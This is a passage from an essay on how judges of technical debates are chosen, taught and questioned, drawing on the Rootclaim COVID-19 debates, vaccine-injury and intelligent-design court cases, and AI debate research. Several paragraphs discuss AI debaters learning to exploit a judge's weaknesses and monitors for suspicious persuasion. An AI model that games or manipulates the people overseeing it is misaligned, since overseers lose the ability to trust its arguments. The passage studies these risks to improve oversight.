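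A judge who can read code could confirm the double subtraction in an afternoon. A judge would need training in epidemiology to decide whether the remaining 1.200 reflects the vaccine or differences between the people who took two doses and those who took none. Kirsch writes in the same newsletter that epidemiologists hate his method because it is unbiased. If he believes this, he has a reason to veto epidemiologists, who are the people best equipped to judge him, and this may account for much of the delay.

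Much of the newsletter is a transcript in which Kirsch asks ChatGPT whether Wilf has lost if the judges are smart, and gets the answer yes. Debaters easily come to define a competent judge as one who would agree with them. Wilf did something similar after losing to Miller by writing that the judges lacked the tools to decide between the two sides. One of those judges, Stansifer, was an applied mathematician. If he lacked the tools for combining probabilities, very few people have them, and Rootclaim would struggle to find an eligible judge for any debate.

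In *The most important unanswered question of the pandemic*, Kirsch later offered a one-hour, $25,000 debate with Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 as the only judge. It would work from the transcript and the slides, in a new session with no memory of earlier conversations. Such a judge is always available and cannot tire. But Kirsch had picked the model and written the terms, which excluded evidence from simulations and told the judge to discount analyses that ignored one particular source of bias. An opponent can distrust those choices as easily as the choice of a human judge. In his next offer, *An open opportunity for my critics to deplatform me on X*, Kirsch wrote that nobody wanted to debate him for money.

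### Can a competent judge be undecided?

Alexander offers a general explanation for this kind of trouble, and credits Miller with publishing it first. Both sides must accept the judges, so a debate needs a subject on which many intelligent people are undecided. Nobody could find good judges for a debate on whether the Earth is flat, because the flat-Earth side would reject anyone who knows it is round, and anyone who was 50-50 would be too strange to trust. Alexander thought even COVID-19 vaccines were close to the limit of what could be debated this way.

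Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose 1,000 scientists have suitable training, of whom 900 reason well and 100 reason badly. On an open question, half of each group is undecided, so 450 of the 500 undecided candidates, or 90%, would be good judges. On a lopsided question, perhaps 1% of the good reasoners are undecided, or nine people, while half of the bad ones still are. Only nine of the 59 undecided candidates, or about 15%, would then be good judges, and requiring judges to be undecided would exclude 891 of the 900 good reasoners.

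The two Rootclaim debates fit the argument, since the COVID-19 origins debate found its judges quickly and the vaccine debate took years. But two cases are weak evidence, and Kirsch's stakes and his distrust of epidemiologists could explain the difference instead. The argument also requires qualified people, not just the public, to be divided. In a poll that Alexander cites, 66% of Americans believed in a lab leak, 16% believed in a natural origin, and only 17% were unsure. Scientists were more evenly divided or had not looked closely, which was enough to make judges available.

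The argument also holds only if a judge with an opinion cannot judge fairly. But in *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961), the US Supreme Court held that jurors may have already formed an opinion of a case if they can lay it aside and decide on the evidence. It still overturned the murder conviction, because eight of the 12 jurors had admitted beforehand that they thought the defendant guilty, and the Court did not believe their assurances that they could be impartial. Rootclaim also relies on assurances, requiring judges to declare that they will examine both hypotheses equally. Its rules exclude people who have publicly endorsed a side, but not people who privately favour one.

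Narrowing the question can make competent people eligible to judge again. A statistician may be certain that vaccines saved lives but have no idea what one set of Czech records shows. By the time Wilf and Kirsch were arguing about those records, a qualified judge could have been undecided about what they showed, even with a settled view on whether vaccines saved lives.

Another option is to reward the debater who moves the judge's opinion further, instead of the one who wins the vote. A judge who starts at 99 to 1 for the majority view and ends at 4 to 1 still votes with the majority, although the minority's case has shifted the odds by a factor of about 25. Rewarding that shift would make the judge's starting opinion matter less, but it would also favour whichever side the judge had heard less from before the debate. Most scientists have never listened to a skilled opponent of vaccines for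 three hours, and some would move a little towards that side on first hearing one, whether or not the opponent was right.

Some critics would rather not hold lopsided debates at all. jkhawes (2023), in *Debating deniers*, argues that putting two people on one screen makes a settled question such as climate change look like an even contest, and that most of the audience cannot tell who is right. Science-Based Medicine, a site that defends mainstream medicine, still held in January 2026 that scientists should usually decline invitations to such debates, though less firmly than before. These objections mostly concern public audiences, so they have less force against a debate before two selected judges who can take weeks to check what they hear.

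Nobody has taken sides on many of the questions in AI oversight, such as whether a program contains a security flaw, so plenty of competent people will be undecided. The harder problem is whether anyone who lacks the debaters' knowledge can have good grounds for choosing between them.

### Brewer's case for trained judges

The legal philosopher Scott Brewer argued in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998) that a non-expert usually cannot make a justified choice between competing scientific experts. Because a verdict can deprive someone of money or liberty, he held that the person deciding it should have justified beliefs about the facts rather than choose arbitrarily. He called this demand intellectual due process.

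Brewer considered how jurors might choose between scientists who contradict each other. Jurors lack the expertise to assess the content of the testimony. Applying general standards of reasoning, such as looking for contradictions, may not help, because two competent experts can each be consistent while one is wrong. Credentials often fail to distinguish the experts, and a non-expert may not know which credentials matter. Demeanour is a worse guide, because lawyers look for witnesses who come across as convincing. Brewer concluded that a non-expert who picks the right scientist has usually been lucky. He proposed that one person wear "two hats", with both the legal authority to decide and competence in the relevant science.

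Goldman's list of evidence, which includes track records and signs of self-interest, is partly a reply to this. It shows that a novice sometimes has better grounds for judging experts than their credentials and manner. Goldman did not claim that novices always have such grounds, so the two philosophers differ mainly over how often a novice lacks them.

The debate proposal's reply is different. Brewer's jurors have to choose between two bodies of testimony, but good debaters can reduce a dispute to points that judges can settle without expertise. The date on which Mr Chen fell ill is one such point, and the double subtraction in Kirsch's program is nearly another. The reply covers only the parts of a dispute that reduce in this way, and Weissman's objection about where the early patients lived was not one of them.

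Brewer's remedy is also hard to apply when a dispute involves several sciences. A judge trained in virology would have been a novice for much of the argument about the market. In some disputes, the choice of the judge's training settles the answer. If the question is whether a forensic technique such as handwriting comparison works, a judge trained in it has already accepted that it does, while a statistician may start out sceptical.

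Another reply is to reject Brewer's test. He asks whether the judge has good reasons for the choice, but people who rely on the verdict may care more about how often such judges are right. If a group of lay judges picked the correct side in 95 of 100 debates with known answers, outsiders would have a reason to trust their next verdict, even if the judges could not fully justify it. Researchers on AI debate take this approach. They have little alternative when an AI system knows more than any human expert, because no person can then be both judge and expert.

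### Testing candidates

In their 2019 paper, Irving and Askell wanted experiments to test how well people judge without training, whether good judges can be told from bad ones, whether this skill carries over from one field to another, and whether training improves it. They suggested comparing a candidate's verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time to think, or experts. Ideally, the test would not depend on ground truth. They did not assume that a good test exists, and they warned that any filter for judges could introduce bias.

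AI debaters will adapt to whoever judges them. A judge who is too easily swayed by confident statistics may still judge ordinary speakers fairly well. But once AI debaters are trained to win that judge's decisions, a system that wins by exploiting the weakness will do so in every debate. A candidate judge's score with human debaters is therefore likely to overstate how well they would judge AI debaters.

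Checking whether candidates agree with other judges is the easiest of these tests but the weakest, because it excludes a judge who notices what the others missed. Comparing candidates with people who had longer to think is more informative. An organiser could give candidates ten hours on a dispute and see how often they reach the verdict that careful judges reached after a hundred hours. That would identify people who need less time, though it would also pass those who share the careful judges' mistakes.

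Training in a related field has the clearest value in a long technical debate, because it lets a judge read the papers that the debaters cite, but it also brings loyalties. Alexander describes leaked messages in which prominent virologists privately gave a lab leak even odds, while agreeing to play the idea down in case the public turned against them and their laboratories. Wilf could hardly have accepted a virologist as a judge. An immunologist and a mathematician were close enough to the subject to follow the evidence and had less at stake in the answer. For most debates, judges like these seem a better choice than specialists in the disputed field or people with no training at all.

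Candidates can easily claim to be open-minded, and the claim is hard to verify. An organiser can ask them for their probabilities before the debate, as some AI debate experiments do, but someone who wants the job can answer 50%. Willingness to change one's mind can also be a fault if the judge sides with whoever spoke last. A fair trial would therefore include some debates in which the candidate starts out wrong, to test whether they change their mind, and others in which they start out right, to test whether they keep their view.

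A measured record of accuracy is harder to fake, and this kind of skill seems to last. Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70% of the forecasters who ranked in the top 2% in one year of a large tournament stayed there the next. But forecasters do not face opponents trying to mislead them, so a debate judge needs a record from debates.

Building a record of a judge's accuracy takes many trial debates. Suppose good judges are right 80% of the time and mediocre ones 60%, and an organiser accepts anyone who judges at least eight of ten trial debates correctly. About 17% of the mediocre candidates will pass and 32% of the good ones will fail. If only one candidate in ten is good, fewer than a third of those who pass will be good. With 50 trials and a pass mark of 36, both error rates drop to about 5 or 6%. Fifty one-hour debates are a reasonable entrance test for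 someone who will judge hundreds more. Fifty debates as long as the COVID-19 debate would take 5,000 hours, which is why organisers of long debates rely on doctorates and reputations instead. The advertisement for the COVID-19 judges and Rootclaim's rules include no request for a record of past accuracy.

Long debates also need people who will finish them. Under Rootclaim's default format, the two sides take turns adding to a shared document for 30 days, and judges have 24 hours to comment after each turn. With the scheduled rest days, that makes about eight deadlines in a month. If a side's first allowance is 10,000 words and each later one is 30% smaller, that side can add about 33,000 words at most. Judges have less work because the rules instruct them to leave checking sources to the opposing side. A judge therefore needs less research skill than van Treuren and Stansifer did, but will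 miss any false citation that the opponent misses.

Few people with ordinary jobs can meet eight deadlines at a day's notice. Those who can are often self-employed or retired, or care enough about the subject to make the time. People who care that much have usually formed an opinion already. Good pay also attracts people who would not do the work out of interest alone.

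## How much of a field must a judge learn first, and how is it taught?

A judge from outside a field may need to learn four things about it: what its technical words mean, how its methods go wrong, which of the cited people and papers are reliable, and what its practitioners consider normal. Vocabulary is the quickest to learn, because somebody has usually written the definitions down. Reliability and normal practice take the longest, as a laboratory test at the center of an American vaccine case illustrates.

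### A measles test in Dublin

More than 5,000 families sought compensation from a US government program, claiming that childhood vaccines had caused autism or a similar disorder. Special masters, judicial officers who sit without a jury, decide such claims. They agreed to hear the scientific arguments through a few test cases, in what became the Omnibus Autism Proceeding. The first concerned a girl named Michelle Cedillo. Special Master Hastings explained in *Cedillo v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2009) that her family's two main medical experts relied on a test by Unigenetics, a Dublin laboratory, which reported measles virus in her intestine six years after her measles, mumps and rubella vaccination.

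The laboratory used the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect, and primers, the short pieces that pick out the stretch to copy. A judge can learn both terms in minutes, but familiar words can cause confusion. Hastings notes that scientists may call an untested idea a "hypothesis" and one supported by evidence a "theory", while the lawyers called everything a theory. A companion decision from the U.S. Court of Federal Claims (2009) records expert testimony that medical papers may use the two words interchangeably.

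Learning how PCR fails might take an afternoon. The technique is so sensitive that a trace of stray material can produce a false positive, and badly chosen primers can copy the wrong genetic material. Laboratories therefore run negative controls, which are samples known not to contain the virus and should test negative. They can also sequence the copied material, reading its genetic letters to check whether it came from the virus. A judge who knows this can ask sensible questions about any PCR result but still can't tell whether to believe the one in dispute.

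Scientists in Dublin reported in a medical journal that they had found measles virus in most of 91 children with developmental disorders and bowel problems, but in few of 70 other children with bowel problems. Ronald Kennedy, a microbiologist who testified for the family, vouched for the scientists' reputation and procedures. Then Stephen Bustin, a molecular biologist, described what he had found in their laboratory. Vaccine manufacturers had hired him for a British lawsuit, which gave him access to the laboratory's equipment and data, and he had spent more than 1,500 hours on the published study.

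Bustin found that the negative controls had come out positive in about a third of the test runs. On two occasions, the technicians had reported finding measles virus after skipping the step that converts its RNA into DNA. PCR can't detect the virus without that step, so the machine must have been detecting contamination. Somebody had also altered the laboratory's notebooks. A judge could not have learned what was in them from general reading about PCR. Bustin spent about 15 times as long on this one laboratory as each judge of the COVID-19 origins debate spent on the whole dispute.

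Even with Bustin's findings, a judge needs to know what laboratories normally do. When two samples from the same source gave opposite results, the Dublin team reported a positive. A layperson might find that reasonable, thinking that a test is more likely to miss a virus than to detect one that isn't there, but Bustin testified that a laboratory should repeat the test. A layperson might also be suspicious of academics who set up a company to sell their tests, but Kennedy said this was common at universities. People mostly learn such things by working in a field for years. A judge has to learn them from those people, who in this case were appearing for one side or the other.

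Hastings could rely on one norm that most sciences share, that other researchers should be able to repeat a finding. A Canadian team tried the Dublin primers on blood cells from 88 children. Nearly every sample seemed positive, whether or not the child had autism. Further checks ruled out all but nine samples. The team managed to sequence seven of those, and all seven were human genetic material. Karen Hepner, a molecular biologist testifying for the family, objected that the virus might be in the gut and not the blood. But the same team had also tested intestinal tissue, with similar results. Hastings concluded that the Dublin tests were unreliable. Several laboratories had taken years to produce the decisive evidence, but he could follow it with a few pages of background.

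### Three hearings and 939 papers

Three special masters each decided one of the first three test cases. Each also attended the other two hearings, because the general scientific evidence applied to all three cases.

| Test case | Hearing dates in 2007 | Experts who testified | Transcript pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedillo | 11–26 June | 16 | 2,917 |
| Hazlehurst | 15–18 October | 4 | 570 |
| Snyder | 5–9 November | 8 | 1,049 |

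If the hearings ran every weekday, each special master listened for 21 days. The reading was probably a larger task. Across the three cases, the two sides filed 50 expert reports and 939 different items of medical literature, from fields including toxicology, genetics and epidemiology. Some items were hundreds of pages long. Hastings doesn't say how many hours he spent, but at one hour per item, the literature alone would take more than five months of full-time work. He closed the record in July 2008 and issued his decision the following February. The decision was 174 pages long, according to a later review by the U.S. Court of Federal Claims.

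Hastings could have decided Michelle's case by rejecting the Dublin result alone, because her experts had made their opinions depend on it. He went on to assess the rest of the family's theory as guidance for the thousands of other claims.

An earlier group of claims shows how much work such guidance can save. Hastings had held a similar proceeding on whether the rubella vaccine can cause chronic joint disease, and published an opinion saying when it can. Seventy later cases settled, the claimants gave up another 52, and he had to rule on only 31, with a limited trial or none. One course of study had served 153 cases, far more than most judges of a technical debate could expect.

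All three special masters, working separately, rejected the claims before them. As with the two COVID-19 judges, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had heard the same experts.

### A judge who had never heard of the theory

The school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, wanted biology pupils to hear a statement presenting intelligent design as an alternative to evolution. Intelligent design is the claim that some features of living things are too complex to have evolved and must have had a designer. Parents sued, and the case went to a federal judge, John E. Jones III. He told Levin (2007), in *Judging Intelligent Design*, that he couldn't remember having come across the idea before he heard about the lawsuit.

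In *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005), Judge Jones describes a trial of 21 days over six weeks. The Christian Century counted nine experts and 25 other witnesses, and the National Center for Science Education's *Design on Trial* (2006) adds 400 exhibits. If the court sat six hours a day, Jones listened for about 126 hours, though much of the testimony concerned the school board's motives. The biologist Kenneth Miller testified first, for a day and a half, according to Education Week (2005). Cavanagh (2005), in *Students Get Lessons in Government, Science During Trial on 'Intelligent Design'*, compared the first weeks to "a very difficult classroom lecture".

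Jones asked whether intelligent design is science and took no position on whether it is true, so he mainly had to learn what is normal in science. He told Levin that he looked at whether scientists generally accept an idea, whether its supporters have published it and put it through peer review, and whether it has survived criticism.

A lay judge can apply these tests fairly quickly, and in this case they all gave the same answer. Michael Behe, the school board's main scientific expert, admitted under cross-examination that no peer-reviewed article gave a detailed, rigorous account of how any biological system had been designed. He also agreed that his definition of science would include astrology. The tests would have been less useful to Hastings, because the Dublin scientists had published their result.

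When Jones did have to follow biology, the experts used examples that needed little background. Behe argued that blood clots through a series of steps that fails if any part is missing, so the system could not have evolved one part at a time. Miller replied that whale and dolphin blood clots without one of the parts, and puffer fish blood clots without three. A judge can follow this exchange without knowing what any of the parts does. Behe had redefined the system to exclude some parts, but Jones thought he had probably done so to avoid the contrary evidence.

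The Dover trial probably makes judging look easier than it usually is. The scientific organizations that had taken a position were all on one side, and the experts on the other side conceded a good deal. Jones didn't have to weigh two bodies of serious research against each other.

### Short courses: from 30 minutes to two weekends

Patent judges often manage with much less teaching. US courts commonly invite each side to explain the invention's background in a "technology tutorial". IP/DE, a blog about patent litigation in Delaware, reports that this is most often a video of 30 minutes or less. That is enough time to teach some vocabulary and show how a device works, but not to examine a laboratory's notebooks. It may be sufficient when the judge's next task is to interpret a patent's wording.

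In 2018, Judge William Alsup asked for a longer lesson in a case in which San Francisco and Oakland were suing five oil companies over the costs of climate change. Each side had two hours, according to RealClimate, a climate science site. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond gives the length as five hours in *Judge Becomes Student in Climate Change Lawsuit "Tutorial" and Other Recent Updates* (2018). That figure may include breaks.

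Fifteen days earlier, Alsup had set out eight questions about science in *Some Questions for the Tutorial* (2018). He asked what caused the ice ages, and why carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation when oxygen and nitrogen do not. He also recalled learning at school that people breathe out carbon dioxide and plants take it in, and asked whether the growing human population was adding to the buildup of the gas.

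The answer takes two sentences. The carbon people breathe out comes from food, and plants took it from the air recently. Breathing therefore returns carbon to the air, while burning coal or oil adds carbon that had been underground for millions of years. A judge who didn't know this could have misunderstood much of the later testimony, and a climate scientist might not have thought to explain it.

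The tutorial covered vocabulary and basic mechanisms. Alsup dismissed the lawsuits three months later on legal grounds, so he never had to choose between rival scientific accounts, and we can't tell whether five hours would have prepared him to do so.

Danish consensus conferences give ordinary citizens more time. A panel of citizens assesses a controversial technology or policy, questions experts in public and writes a joint report. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026) describes panels of 12 to 16 people who study for two weekends before the conference. Participedia describes a four-day conference in which experts present their answers on the first day, discussion continues on the second, and the panel writes until the fourth morning. With two full weekends of study, that makes eight days, or about 64 hours at eight hours a day, half of them before the public hearing.

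Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, studied a 2003 conference on environmental economics, which includes methods for putting a price on damage to nature. The economists had to defend assumptions they normally took for granted, and Blok thinks they had limited success. Challenges from other experts on the program helped the citizens see where those assumptions were. The conference suggests that a few days' study can equip people to question a profession's assumptions. It doesn't show that the citizens judged correctly, since their report was about policy and there were no established correct answers to check it against.

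The Open University asks its students whether panel members are still lay people after this much study. Somebody who has spent two weekends on environmental economics is still a layperson for the purpose of judging a debate. They may understand why economists disagree about the value of a forest, but they could not produce a competent estimate of it.

### Choosing judges who have already done some of the study

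In 1967, the American physicist and engineer Arthur Kantrowitz proposed another way to save time, by using scientists from neighboring fields as judges. They would already understand experiments, statistics and scientific publishing, but would have no position of their own to defend. In what became known as the "science court", opposing advocates would argue before these judges over the scientific facts behind a public controversy and cross-examine each other. The judges would rule only on the facts and leave the policy to elected politicians. The proposal attracted official interest in the 1970s but never became a permanent institution.

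Judges like these would have a head start on the two slowest kinds of learning. A chemist knows from experience that a single striking result often fails to hold up, and knows how a careful researcher reacts when two measurements disagree. The judges of the COVID-19 debate had some of this head start.

But general scientific experience may not extend to the point in dispute. Diane Griffin, a government witness in the Cedillo case, had credentials as a measles expert that Hastings called extraordinary. She thought the Dublin tests were unreliable, but said she wasn't an expert in PCR, and Hastings chose not to rely on her opinion about them. If a leading measles researcher may not know enough to judge a measles test, a physicist on a science court would also have needed teaching, and so would most judges trained as Brewer wanted.

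### Half an hour with a search engine

A judge could also skip the lessons and look things up as they arise. The GPQA test (Rein et al., 2023) gives some idea of how well this works for hard questions. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-choice questions and tried to make them impossible to answer by searching the web. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the relevant field spent more than 30 minutes on an average question, with full web access, and scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. Experts in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting errors identified in retrospect.

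The non-experts gained very little from their half hour. If a person either knows an answer or guesses at random, someone who scores 34% knew about 12% of the answers and got the other 22 points by guessing on the remaining 88%. On the same assumption, the experts knew 53% of the answers before any allowance for errors.

These questions are harder to look up than most because their writers designed them to be. Scores on GPQA Diamond, the most difficult part of the test, are even less typical. Its 198 questions were chosen because two experts answered them correctly and most of the non-experts got them wrong, so the non-experts were bound to score low on them.

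Answering a question alone is also a different task from judging a debate about it. Suppose the question is which compound a chemical reaction will produce. Someone working alone has to identify the type of reaction, find the rules that govern it, and apply them in the right order without knowing which step is likely to cause trouble. In a debate, one side says the reaction produces compound A and the other says B. If they agree on everything except which of two carbon atoms is attacked first, the judge can spend the whole half hour on that, and the debaters may provide the relevant textbook page.

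However, nobody is trying to mislead a person who searches alone. A dishonest debater can steer the argument towards a rule with an obscure exception and quote only the rule. The judge then needs the other debater to point out the exception, and must know enough chemistry to see that it applies.

The number of options also affects the score. Someone who knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 34% with four options, as in GPQA, but 56% with two, so GPQA's 34% isn't directly comparable with the accuracy of judges in a two-sided debate. The result still suggests that if the debaters can't narrow the question and the judge has to work out the answer, half an hour of searching is unlikely to be enough.

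### Does the debate itself teach?

Jones and Hastings learned much of their science from the opposing experts, through testimony and the papers they filed. A textbook covers a whole field because its author can't know what the reader will need, but debaters have a reason to explain the parts that affect the result. Hastings had to understand primers in some detail, but he could ignore most of molecular biology. Alexander found watching the COVID-19 debate more instructive than studying alone.

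Still, a judge who learns only from the debate will have gaps in their knowledge. Neither side will explain a fact that both have overlooked, and if only one side has an expert on a subject, the judge hears only one account of it. At the Dover trial, the paleontologist Kevin Padian was the only expert on fossils, and Judge Jones treated his evidence as unrebutted. Padian's evidence was sound, but a judge in that position has little protection if the only expert is wrong.

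The judge also hears the opening arguments when least able to evaluate them, and may form an impression that later learning doesn't correct. Transcripts help because the judge can reread those arguments after learning the vocabulary. The Danish panels study first, so they also know something about the subject when they choose their questions and experts.

An organizer with 20 hours of a judge's time could spend all of it on the debate, or five hours on teaching and 15 on the debate. Neither Jones's court nor the special masters tried their cases both ways, so we can't tell from their records which is better. An experiment could give the two schedules to different judges, using questions with known answers. Until then, a short opening lesson on vocabulary and basic methods seems worth the time, because the rest of the debate depends on them. The reliability of a particular laboratory can wait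 until a debater brings it up.

### Who should teach the judge?

The people who know a subject best are often the debaters, who want to win. Courts have tried several ways around this.

Alsup let both sides teach him and then made them commit to their positions. Chevron's lawyer, Theodore Boutrous, presented the science while the other four oil companies said nothing. Science Friday's *Climate Science Goes to Court in California Oil Case* reports that Alsup seemed surprised to learn, late in the day, that Boutrous was speaking only for Chevron. In his *Notice to Defendants re Tutorial* (2018), Alsup ordered the others to explain within two weeks any disagreement with Boutrous's presentation, so they could no longer stay silent and dispute the basics later. A judge can fairly safely learn from a statement that both sides have accepted on the record, because either side could have gained by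 objecting if it was wrong.

Outsiders may also want to teach the judge, and a judge who accepts every such offer will soon have to hear another debate. Two days before the tutorial, Happer, Koonin and Lindzen (2018), in *Admin. Motion for Leave to Submit Tutorial Presentation*, asked to give their own answers to Alsup's questions. All three are scientists known for doubting mainstream views on climate change.

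The two sides can also write the lesson together. WIPO's *An International Guide to Patent Case Management for Judges* describes primers that cover only the undisputed technology, and statements that list what the parties agree and disagree about. It also says that in complex Australian patent cases, a court may have opposing experts each give a short tutorial before they give evidence. An agreed primer takes the judge little time and is hard for one side to slant. But it leaves out any background that the sides dispute, and IP/DE observes that what counts as background depends on which side is presenting it. In the Cedillo case, a primer could have explained how PCR works, but the parties would never have agreed on what it should say about the Dublin laboratory.

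A neutral body can write the lesson instead. US federal judges have a *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, produced by the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges* (Eos, 2026) quotes Nancy Gertner, a retired judge, who said she had used the manual to supplement "and sometimes to supplant" what lawyers told her. A new edition in December 2025 added a 90-page chapter on climate science. In January, 27 Republican state attorneys general demanded its removal, and the Center took it out in February 2026. The Academies kept the chapter online until August, then withdrew it pending an independent review of how they had produced it.

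The critics' best point is about the climate chapter authors' connections. The National Law Review's *The Reference Manual Fails Its Own Test* (2026) points out that they thanked the director of their research center, who was also counsel to a law firm representing local governments against fossil fuel companies. The manual didn't disclose this. The authors answered that scientists and judges had reviewed the chapter to the same standard as every other, according to Scientific American's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges' manual* (2026). Removing the chapter didn't make judges' education neutral either. In a letter quoted in *'Political Attack'*, twenty-eight contributors to the manual complained that judges would have no tool to evaluate "adversarially hired and paid witnesses".

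An undisclosed interest is a good reason to check a chapter, but it doesn't show that the physics in it is wrong. Removing all 90 pages also deprived judges of material that no party might have disputed, such as how the greenhouse effect works. Consensus conferences use a milder remedy, in which experts review the introductory material, often written by a journalist, before the citizens see it. In the version that newDemocracy's *Consensus Conferences* describes, reviewers can add to the material but can't veto it. Under that rule, a critic of the climate chapter could have attached a page about the authors' connections or about weaknesses in the research. The drawback is that a judge has to read all the additions, including bad ones, and Gertner saw no duty to give equal time to people who believe the Earth is flat.

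In AI debate, a third AI model could teach the judge patiently and at little cost. But it might make the same mistakes as the debaters, who could also learn to exploit its weaknesses as they would a judge's. One precaution, borrowed from Alsup, would be to let both debaters object to any sentence of the lesson before the judge relies on it. This would catch errors that at least one debater recognizes and would gain by exposing.

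Finding someone to teach a judge what is normal may be harder when AI systems produced the work. Hastings could ask people who had spent decades in laboratories whether a careful team would repeat a test. If AI systems develop a method that no person has used, the judge will have no experienced person to ask.

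## What do a judge's questions achieve?

Even a well-prepared judge will meet points in a debate that no lesson covered. The judge can ask about them to clear up a term, make a debater commit to a claim, or get a source. A question can also show the debaters what the judge is thinking, so that they can address it. This last use is the most controversial, because it gives information to people who are trying to win.

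### Four uses in the COVID-19 debate

The judges of the COVID-19 debate sent written questions before each session and asked more during it. The arguments they heard show where each kind of question is useful.

Wilf argued that an infected visitor had set off a "super-spreader event" at the Huanan market, and Miller kept objecting to the phrase. A judge who asks both men what such an event would look like learns that they disagree about when the cases appeared. A newcomer might otherwise think they were arguing about how crowded the market was. One visitor who infected many people at once would produce a sudden batch of cases, but Miller said there was one case on the first day and a few more on each of the following days, which is how the virus normally spreads.

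Asking for a commitment matters most when a debater's position might shift. In the first session, Wilf put the chance that a leaked virus would first show up at the market at between 0.4% and 4%. By the third session, he had raised it to 10%. His final weight for the market evidence was 2 to 1 in favor of an animal origin, which implies a 20% chance that a natural outbreak would first show up there. With the same 20%, his earlier figures would have given a weight between 5 to 1 and 50 to 1. Debaters can have good reasons to revise an estimate, but a judge who never asked for an early figure may not notice the revision and so may not ask what changed.

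A judge who asks where a piece of evidence came from, and not only how much of it there is, can rule it out altogether. The early virus came in two lineages, A and B, which differ at two positions in the genome. Wilf's side pointed to a few samples that seemed to be halfway between them, which would suggest that one lineage had turned into the other while spreading unnoticed in people. Miller answered that these samples came from incomplete sequences, and that the same software had filled the gaps in all of them with the most likely letters. Some samples had A's letter at the first position and B's at the second, while others had the reverse. A virus that changes one letter at a time would pass through only one of those forms on its way from A to B, so at least one kind had to be an error.

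Judges can also use questions to check their own reasoning. Both judges took Wilf's cautious figure of 20 to 1 for the insertion in the virus's genome more or less at face value. Either of them could have said during the debate, "I plan to use your 20 as it stands. Is that what you intend?" Wilf would have objected, and Miller could have answered him before the verdict.

### Wilf's plan for regular feedback

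After losing, Wilf wanted more frequent checks on the judges' thinking, which would let a debater find out about a problem like this in time to fix it. He also wanted to switch to writing, which would give a debater slower than Miller time to look things up.

Under the rules Rootclaim offers challengers, Rootclaim first posts its updated analysis in a shared document, and the judges have 72 hours to ask for clarification or point out mistakes. The challenger then has ten days to respond, followed by another 72 hours for the judges. The month of alternating turns follows, then a live debate, for which the judges can list in advance the issues they want to hear more about. Whenever one side answers a judge's question, the other gets equal time to reply. The debaters can't introduce new information at this stage unless both agree or the judges ask for it.

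Under these rules, a debater's answers to a judge's written questions about sources count towards the debater's shrinking word limit. A side that starts with 10,000 words has about 2,400 left for its fifth turn, and a 400-word answer would use up a sixth of them. Judges tend to ask more about a case they find confusing, so the side whose case is harder to explain uses more of its words on answers. A small separate allowance for answers would solve this.

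The larger worry is that feedback lets debaters tailor their arguments to the judge's reactions. In 2014, a virologist photographed a raccoon dog for sale at the Huanan market to illustrate where a pandemic might start, and Miller used the picture to good effect. If a judge called it striking, Miller would have a reason to show more pictures. Wilf objected that people found the photograph by searching for it after the pandemic, and that nobody knows how many other places virologists had photographed for the same reason. A judge who asks how many such photographs exist reveals less about their reactions and learns more about how strong the picture is as evidence.

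Rootclaim's format gives some protection because both sides can see the judges' comments and reply to them. Such comments would also bring out some arguments earlier. After the COVID-19 verdict, Wilf asked the judges to correct what he saw as mistakes in their written statements, which delayed publication. If he had learned of these disagreements during the debate, he could have objected then, and Miller could have responded.

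Keeping the judge silent is less of a safeguard when the debaters are AIs. A system trained on thousands of verdicts can learn what persuades judges even if they never speak, though feedback during a debate would also help it adapt to a particular judge. Elizabeth Barnes, who worked on OpenAI's human debates, told Filan in a podcast interview that separate monitors could watch for suspicious persuasion, and that the rules could ban some kinds of argument. She thought such measures could fix many of the problems people first notice with debate, but she wasn't confident that they would be enough.

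### What happens when jurors can ask

Jurors in American courts have traditionally listened in silence. Where a court allows questions, jurors usually write them down, and the judge discusses them with the lawyers before asking the witness the permitted ones. Critics feared that jurors' questions would slow trials and turn jurors into advocates.

Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod tested these fears in *Juror Notetaking and Question Asking During Trials* (1994). Their experiment covered 75 civil and 85 criminal trials in 33 states and randomly assigned which juries could ask questions. Jurors who could ask felt better informed and were more confident that they had enough evidence to decide. The questions didn't slow the trials much, but they rarely brought out important evidence that the lawyers had missed. Heuer and Penrod couldn't tell whether the verdicts became more accurate, because they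 had no independent way to know the correct verdict in a real trial.

For *Juror Questions During Trial* (2006), Diamond, Rose and colleagues filmed jury deliberations in 50 civil cases, with permission from a court in Arizona, and saw how jurors used the answers to their questions. The jurors submitted 829 questions, about 17 per trial, and the judges allowed roughly three-quarters of them. Jurors mainly wanted to clarify testimony, fill gaps and check one witness's account against another's. They didn't become advocates, and the answers didn't dominate their deliberations.

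Researchers can test understanding better in a mock trial, because they can write a quiz about the evidence. Dann, Hans and Kaye did this in *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2006). They recruited 480 people from a Delaware jury pool, formed 60 juries of eight, and showed them a videotaped armed robbery trial. The prosecution relied on mitochondrial DNA from hairs, and the two sides' experts disagreed about how much it proved. People inherit this kind of DNA from their mothers, so a match can't distinguish a suspect from his brother, and some unrelated people will match too.

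The chance to ask questions made no clear difference to jurors' understanding, while a checklist about the DNA evidence and a notebook of trial materials improved it modestly. Some of the juries compared had no special help. Others could take notes, and some of those could also ask questions, use the checklist, or consult the notebook.

One likely reason is that jurors have to know what they don't understand before they can ask about it. Someone who has never heard that brothers share mitochondrial DNA may think a match settles the case and ask nothing. A checklist can include this fact, but whoever writes it has to know in advance where a layperson will go wrong, which is easier for a familiar type of evidence than for a new scientific dispute.

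### Questions in AI debates

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) compared AI debates with and without questions from the judge. Two copies of a language model argued for different answers to a question about a story. The judge couldn't read the story, but saw quotations that software had checked against it. In the "static" version, the judge read a finished debate. In the "interactive" version, the judge could question the debaters between rounds.

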